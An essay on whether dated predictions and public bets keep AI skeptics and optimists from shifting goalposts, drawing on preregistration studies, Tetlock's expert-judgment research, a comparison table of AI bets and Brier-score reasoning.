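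AI optimists have made economic claims for decades. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* recalls that Elon Musk has speculated about growth of more than 100% a year. It also quotes a forecast Kling made more than two decades ago, that wealth would make America's mountain of debt look like a molehill by 2040. Skeptics who bet against such claims are responding to what optimists have said. Employment figures, for example, are an obvious way to check Suleyman's claim that AI will automate most office work within 18 months.

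People can also doubt that AI will transform the economy while having great respect for the technology. Arvind Narayanan expects institutions to adopt AI slowly however capable it becomes. One of deBoer's readers, who uses AI every day, thought it quite defensible to say that many industries will adopt it without a surge in GDP or mass unemployment. People who held this view before AI started passing exams have not changed their standard by holding it now.

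Caplan is harder to judge because he has bet on both AI's exam performance and its economic effects. His two forecasts are compatible, and he has not used the economic one to retract his admission that he was wrong about the exam. But the exam bet's terms did not specify what an A would imply for the economy, so an outsider cannot tell whether he always saw the two questions as separate.

Optimists sometimes rely on the same distinction. After Alexander published his June forecast, a reader argued that anyone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 should take a 3-to-1 bet that knowledge-work employment will collapse by the end of that year. Others replied that what AI "can do" is different from what it "does do". One multiplied the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 by the 25% chance that adoption would lag by less than three years, and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would do half of knowledge work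 by 2030. Another argued that if AI did 90% of today's work, the remaining 10% might become so valuable that firms hired more people to do it.

These are good replies, but a skeptic could also use them to explain why a normal economy in 2030 is compatible with AGI, or why AGI would not refute a forecast of slow growth. An optimist who declines to bet on unemployment because AI's economic effects may be delayed cannot treat a skeptic's bet on unemployment as a denial of what AI can do.

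A skeptic could win a bet like deBoer's even if AI passed every test of ability. AI could complete all ten Marcus–Brundage tasks in 2027, and all 17 of deBoer's conditions could still hold in February 2029 because most firms had only begun to reorganize their work. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 did not directly affect any of his conditions.

Such a win would therefore be weak evidence about what AI can do. Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work will exist by the deadline. She thinks deBoer's conditions have a 75% chance of holding if it does exist, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If deBoer won, her estimate would fall only to 36%. If he lost, it would rise to about 63%, provided he lost because of something like a surge in productivity and not because half the jobs in one small trade disappeared.

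Alexander's definitions suggest that two bets with separate deadlines would work better. The first would be on when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the second on when it does half of them. Employment statistics could settle the second, although the bettors would have to agree on which jobs count as knowledge work. The first would need a panel of judges or a very large trial, an expense that deBoer's method avoids.

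## Whether committing in advance prevents goalpost shifting

People who ask skeptics for dated predictions usually assume that a written standard prevents goalpost shifting, because anyone can compare a later claim with the original wording, and an author who shifts loses money or reputation. This works only if the text stays as written, the author keeps interpreting it the same way, and a loss changes the author's mind. A commitment can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Rodney Brooks, for example, left nearly all of his 2018 wording alone, but he gave himself a good grade by counting language models as something "beyond deep learning", two years after writing that he would probably deserve a bad one.

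### Fixed texts and unreported departures

Skeptics have seldom rewritten a commitment. One date in Brooks's tables moved by a year, apparently through a copying error, and Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published both amendments to their bet. There is much more evidence from science, where many psychologists and medical researchers now preregister their studies. Before they collect data, they post their hypotheses and planned analyses in a public repository, which keeps a dated copy. This should stop them from searching the results for a pattern and then claiming they had predicted it.

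Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked something basic, such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. The original researchers had followed their plan throughout in two of the remaining 27 studies, disclosed every departure in one, and left at least one departure partly or wholly undisclosed in 24. This count was lenient, since the raters assumed there was no departure whenever they could reconcile the plan with the article.

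Some departures were harmless, as when one team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and reported it. Researchers fully disclosed departures from the planned sample size in six of 11 studies, but departures from the rules for excluding data in only five of 17 and from the planned analysis in only five of 18. A changed exclusion rule is harder to spot than a changed sample size because it takes judgment to see, and the researchers themselves may not notice it. Brooks's scorecard has a similar pattern. His 30% threshold for electric cars leaves little room for argument, and his disputed grades all depend on how words are interpreted.

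Medical researchers also depart from their plans. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites an audit of clinical trials in which only 13% reported their outcomes exactly as registered. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* uses a looser standard, counting only differences in the main outcome, and cites a review of 27 studies in which the median rate of such differences was 31%. It also describes research on stroke trials in which negative findings tended to go with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones, a pattern unlikely to result from random slips.

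These rates probably overstate the problem for public predictions. A study involves dozens of small decisions, while most predictions have one outcome. The journal also awarded its badge without reviewing the plans, whereas a bet has an opponent who reads the terms with money at stake. A self-graded scorecard resembles a preregistered study more than a bet does, because one person writes the plan, reports the result and grades it. Brooks reprinted his tables every year, which made checking easier, and a fair outsider could have graded only five of his 53 dates differently.

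### Who approves the wording

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The average share of results that supported the hypothesis was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. If a dated plan were enough to restrain researchers, the preregistered share should have been lower. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116, so writing a plan may improve a study's design without doing much to restrain the analysis.

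They also departed from their own plan by dropping hypotheses that predicted no effect. They explained why and reported the comparison both ways, with almost identical results, so the change did readers no harm.

Psychologists have also tried a stricter format called a registered report. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. The data supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

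Neither comparison is an experiment, because researchers choose whether to preregister, and some may save the stricter format for ideas they doubt. The two teams also counted differently, which helps explain why the share of positive results in ordinary articles was 68% in one comparison and 96% in the other. A simple registry is sometimes associated with a large drop in positive results too. In parapsychology, *Study preregistration* reports support for 16 of 100 preregistered hypotheses and 95 of 204 others, although 15 of the 53 eligible registered studies had no posted results.

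Still, the evidence suggests that dating a prediction does less to prevent goalpost shifting than outside review combined with a promise to publish. An accepted bet provides rough equivalents of both, because each side has a reason to challenge loose wording before signing, and the bet must be settled even if the loser would rather not mention it. Benjamin Moll and his opponents negotiated their growth bet in public and added clauses on recessions, data revisions and counting AI systems as people. In 2017, Brooks had no opponent to ask him whether a neural network could be "beyond deep learning".

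Bets are only partly comparable to registered reports, which also remove journals' bias toward positive results, because no journal decides whether a bet gets published. The closest equivalent to that bias is a forecaster's choice of which old predictions to review. Marcus's yearly lists, for example, leave out his August 2024 forecast that the AI bubble would collapse within weeks.

Some preregistered plans state no hypothesis for the final article to depart from. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, covers 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis. The original plans for 80 of them did not include one. Of the 54 plans that did, 13 (24%) had a different hypothesis from the article. A public prediction without a threshold, such as Brooks's 2025 prediction about language models, has the same weakness as the 80 plans without a hypothesis.

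### What people do when they lose

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's summary of the book, *Expert Political judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or growing stronger at the next election. The project ran for almost 20 years. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner’s Superforecasting* puts the total at roughly 28,000 predictions and repeats the finding that the average expert did about as well as a chimpanzee throwing darts.

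According to CXO Advisory, Tetlock's chapter "Honoring Reputational Bets" examined whether experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds as much as Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory, which is odds of 4 to 1, and says in advance that a certain event is four times as likely if a rival theory is right. If the event happens, her odds should fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. Many experts changed their minds less than the rule required, explaining that they had almost been right, had only got the timing wrong, or had been unlucky.

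Each of these excuses changes the "four times as likely" figure after the event. A fluke is about equally likely under both theories, so it isn't evidence for either. The outcome is sometimes a fluke, but the expert's original figure should already have allowed for that. Most public bets specify who pays but include no such figure, so the loser can decide afterwards what the loss meant. Kelvin was unusual in saying, before his bet on the mathematics olympiad began, what he would conclude if AI did not come close to a medal.

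People who predicted that something would happen can excuse a miss by saying that only the timing was off. An AI optimist can say this when a machine is late, and so can a skeptic who expected a market crash by a certain month. The excuse doesn't help a skeptic who said that a machine would not do something before 2032 and then sees it happen in 2024. That skeptic can instead argue that what happened is not what the prediction meant, as Brooks does about Waymo's taxis. Critics usually mean this kind of reinterpretation when they complain of goalpost shifting, so a skeptic's commitment needs a narrow definition of the event even more than it needs a date.

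The people who lost bets about AI behaved better than the experts Tetlock studied. Matthew Barnett paid almost three years early, and Bryan Caplan admitted after one exam that his general rule about technology had failed. Paul Christiano blamed his own forecast, although he could have blamed bad timing because Waymo listed enough cities three years after his deadline.

It is hard to know how much of this the bets caused. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, so they could hold on to a failed theory without embarrassment. People who lose a public bet have a harder time denying it, though admitting it is also more humiliating. Barnett, Caplan and Christiano enjoy forecasting and write for readers who admire a graceful concession, so they might have changed their minds without any money at stake. Brooks and Marcus have not faced the same test, because Brooks has staked only his reputation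 on his scorecard and Marcus's bet with Brundage is still open.

### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Who wrote the terms | Who judges | At stake | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's chess wager, 1968 | Both sides, orally | The bettors | £1,250 against Levy | Timing, by a few days, without objection |
| Brooks's 2018 tables | Brooks | Brooks | Reputation | Interpretation of several entries, one date, and the timing of seven verdicts |
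| Brooks's five predictions, 2025 | Brooks | Brooks | Reputation | Interpretation, possibly, if links count as explaining an answer |
| Marcus's yearly lists | Marcus | Marcus | Reputation | Choice of next question |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Both, from Marcus's earlier lists | A panel they have yet to choose | $2,000 against $20,000, for charity | Wording of two tasks, by agreement |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones | The skeptics | The bettors | $500 against $500, and $500 against $1,500 | Nothing in the terms, but Barnett came to think several tests too easy |
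| Caplan's exams | Both | Caplan, with an appeal to another economist | $500 a side | Nothing so far |
| Alexander's five pictures | Alexander | Gwern Branwen | $100 | Interpretation, when Alexander claimed victory too early and then withdrew |
| Christiano's driverless taxis | Christiano | The bettors | Not published | Nothing |
| deBoer's 17 conditions | deBoer | Mostly official statistics | $5,000, if anyone accepts | Timing, in Alexander's counteroffer |
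| Moll and Ho on explosive growth | Both sides | Official statistics | $240,000 against $60,000 | Nothing so far |
| Caplan and Karnofsky on world output | Both | Caplan | $1,000 against $5,000 | Nothing so far |
| Remmelt's AI crash | Both | Company revenue | $5,000 against $25,000 | Nothing in the terms, but Remmelt halved his own estimate |

The wording of the bets and predictions has hardly changed, and both men agreed to the change in the Marcus–Brundage bet. Brooks, who grades himself, has shifted his interpretation the most. Alexander also shifted his when he declared victory before the named judge had ruled. The size of the stake seems to matter less than whether an opponent can object. Vitor had only $100 at stake, but criticism was enough to make Alexander withdraw his early claim.

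However, four of the nine accepted bets in the table are still open, including both of Caplan's and by far the largest, so "nothing so far" is weak evidence. Caplan's promise to judge fairly whether world output has "plausibly" quadrupled will be more convincing if he ever has to rule against himself.

### Choosing what to commit to

Even a skeptic who keeps every commitment has committed only to the claims they chose. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress on unsolved mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later. Marcus had put neither a date nor a stake on his dismissal, so it doesn't count against him on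 any scorecard. Brooks's tables likewise omit his 2017 remark about programs that could not understand code.

A skeptic's safest claims rarely become bets, because nobody will take the other side, but they can fill a scorecard. Twelve of Marcus's 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were very safe. Some of the boldest claims on both sides never become bets either. For example, Elon Musk ignored Marcus's offers to bet.

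Most skeptics make no checkable commitment, and those who do may not be typical. Tetlock found that his best forecasters were eclectic thinkers who tolerated counterarguments and hedged their predictions, while journalists preferred more decisive and flamboyant experts. A million-dollar challenge on social media probably attracts the flamboyant type. A cautious academic who thinks AI will spread slowly has little to gain from issuing one, so the public record may be better evidence about combative skeptics than about careful ones.

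The choice of which predictions to grade can even reverse the overall conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the 11 it listed in September, five had come due. One of those five was correct, a forecast of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The other four were by people who expected fast change, including Musk, who had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. A reader who saw only this list would think that people greatly overestimate AI, while Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated it. Both can be right, because the ledger collects striking promises by famous people and Todd mostly examines what panels of forecasters expected.

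The ledger also shows that an outside grader can change a prediction's meaning. It counts Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists as a failure because the number of radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That figure measures jobs, not how well programs read scans. Two AI models reached the same verdict in a blind check, but their agreement is little help if the test measures the wrong thing.

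The obvious remedy is for a third party to choose the questions and put the same ones to everyone. Skeptics and optimists would then have to answer questions they might otherwise avoid, and readers could compare their scores directly.

### Forecasts that someone else settles

In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who expects AI to advance quickly, answered a survey about 2025. The organizers chose the questions and later judged the outcomes. She overestimated most of the benchmark scores but underestimated revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be bringing in a combined $17 billion a year by December 2025, and the organizers put the figure at $30.5 billion.

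Cotra suspected that part of her revenue error came from the organizers' starting figure for 2024, which was $4.5 billion, while a friend estimated $6.4 billion. Readers can test this explanation, although it resembles the excuses Tetlock collected. With the higher starting figure, revenue grew 4.8-fold instead of 6.8-fold. She had forecast 3.8-fold growth, so the correction reduces her error but doesn't eliminate it.

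Her main forecast for 2026 was about METR's headline figure, the length of software task that the best AI model completes about half the time. On 14 January she gave a middle estimate of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. On 5 March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her estimate was far too low. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours and had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She now expected more than 100 hours by December.

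This was a large change, but it was not goalpost shifting, because she left the January forecast in place for readers to score and publicly admitted her mistake ten months before she had to.

Committing in advance cannot prevent a different problem with Cotra's forecast, which may never get a precise answer even though nobody has changed its terms. METR was running out of hard enough tasks. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build new tasks quickly enough to measure the models of late 2026. She has also joined METR, so her employer now produces the number that would settle the forecast.

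Cotra's predictions are less formal than Brooks's tables but easier to score, because they cover both likely and unlikely tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five others. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the first five and one of the second five. One of the likely tasks was playing a game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. According to *hurtling through 2026*, Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours of play.

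Todd's review shows that even well-informed people did badly on some questions. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd, who had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year early. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so skeptics whose doubts are about the economy have not been proven wrong so far.

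"Almost everyone" is a little too strong for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on most of the other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. The biggest misses came in 2026, mostly in mathematics.

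Some optimists predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario of very rapid progress. In February they found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they put it at about 75%. Like Brooks, they graded themselves, and they could choose the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure to 75%. They published both figures and put the less flattering one first.

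These results are a baseline for judging skeptics' predictions. A skeptic who did not expect AI to solve famous mathematical problems in 2026 made the same mistake as most AI researchers, so the error is poor evidence of stubbornness. But that skeptic also deserves no credit for independent judgment, and anyone more doubtful than the researchers predicted less accurately.

Brooks and Todd each concluded that their errors supported what they already believed. Brooks, who thinks people expect too much of technology, found that he had been a little too optimistic. Todd, who thinks people underrate AI, found that his forecasts had been too slow. They may both be right, since Brooks wrote mostly about cars, robots and rockets and Todd about software. Still, readers should be wary when all the mistakes a forecaster admits support their argument. Cotra's errors for 2025 went both ways, which makes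 her review easier to trust.

### Credit for being wrong in public

If critics punish a failed prediction more than a vague one, sensible people will make vague predictions. On this view, a skeptic who publishes a checkable claim deserves some credit even when it fails, because everyone learns something from the failure. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, made a similar point about Marcus in July 2026. The reply was that overconfidence should still count against Marcus.

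The Brier score shows why both are reasonable. Treat someone who makes no prediction as if they had said 50%, which always scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16,

which is better than silence. But each of her failures scores 0.64, so a critic who looks only at a failure will think she should have kept quiet. Now take a forecaster who says 95% and is right only 60% of the time. He averages

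0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36,

which is worse than silence. He has still done readers a service by making claims they can check, but they should trust his next one less.

Marcus usually gives a level of confidence without a probability, or gives neither, so nobody can say exactly how overconfident he has been. If "pure fantasy" meant a 1% chance that AI would soon solve a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes, his squared error would be 0.98. Todd expected much faster progress, yet his 7% forecast had a squared error of 0.86, which is only slightly better. But Todd had recorded a number, and when it failed he published it again and called it "woefully off".
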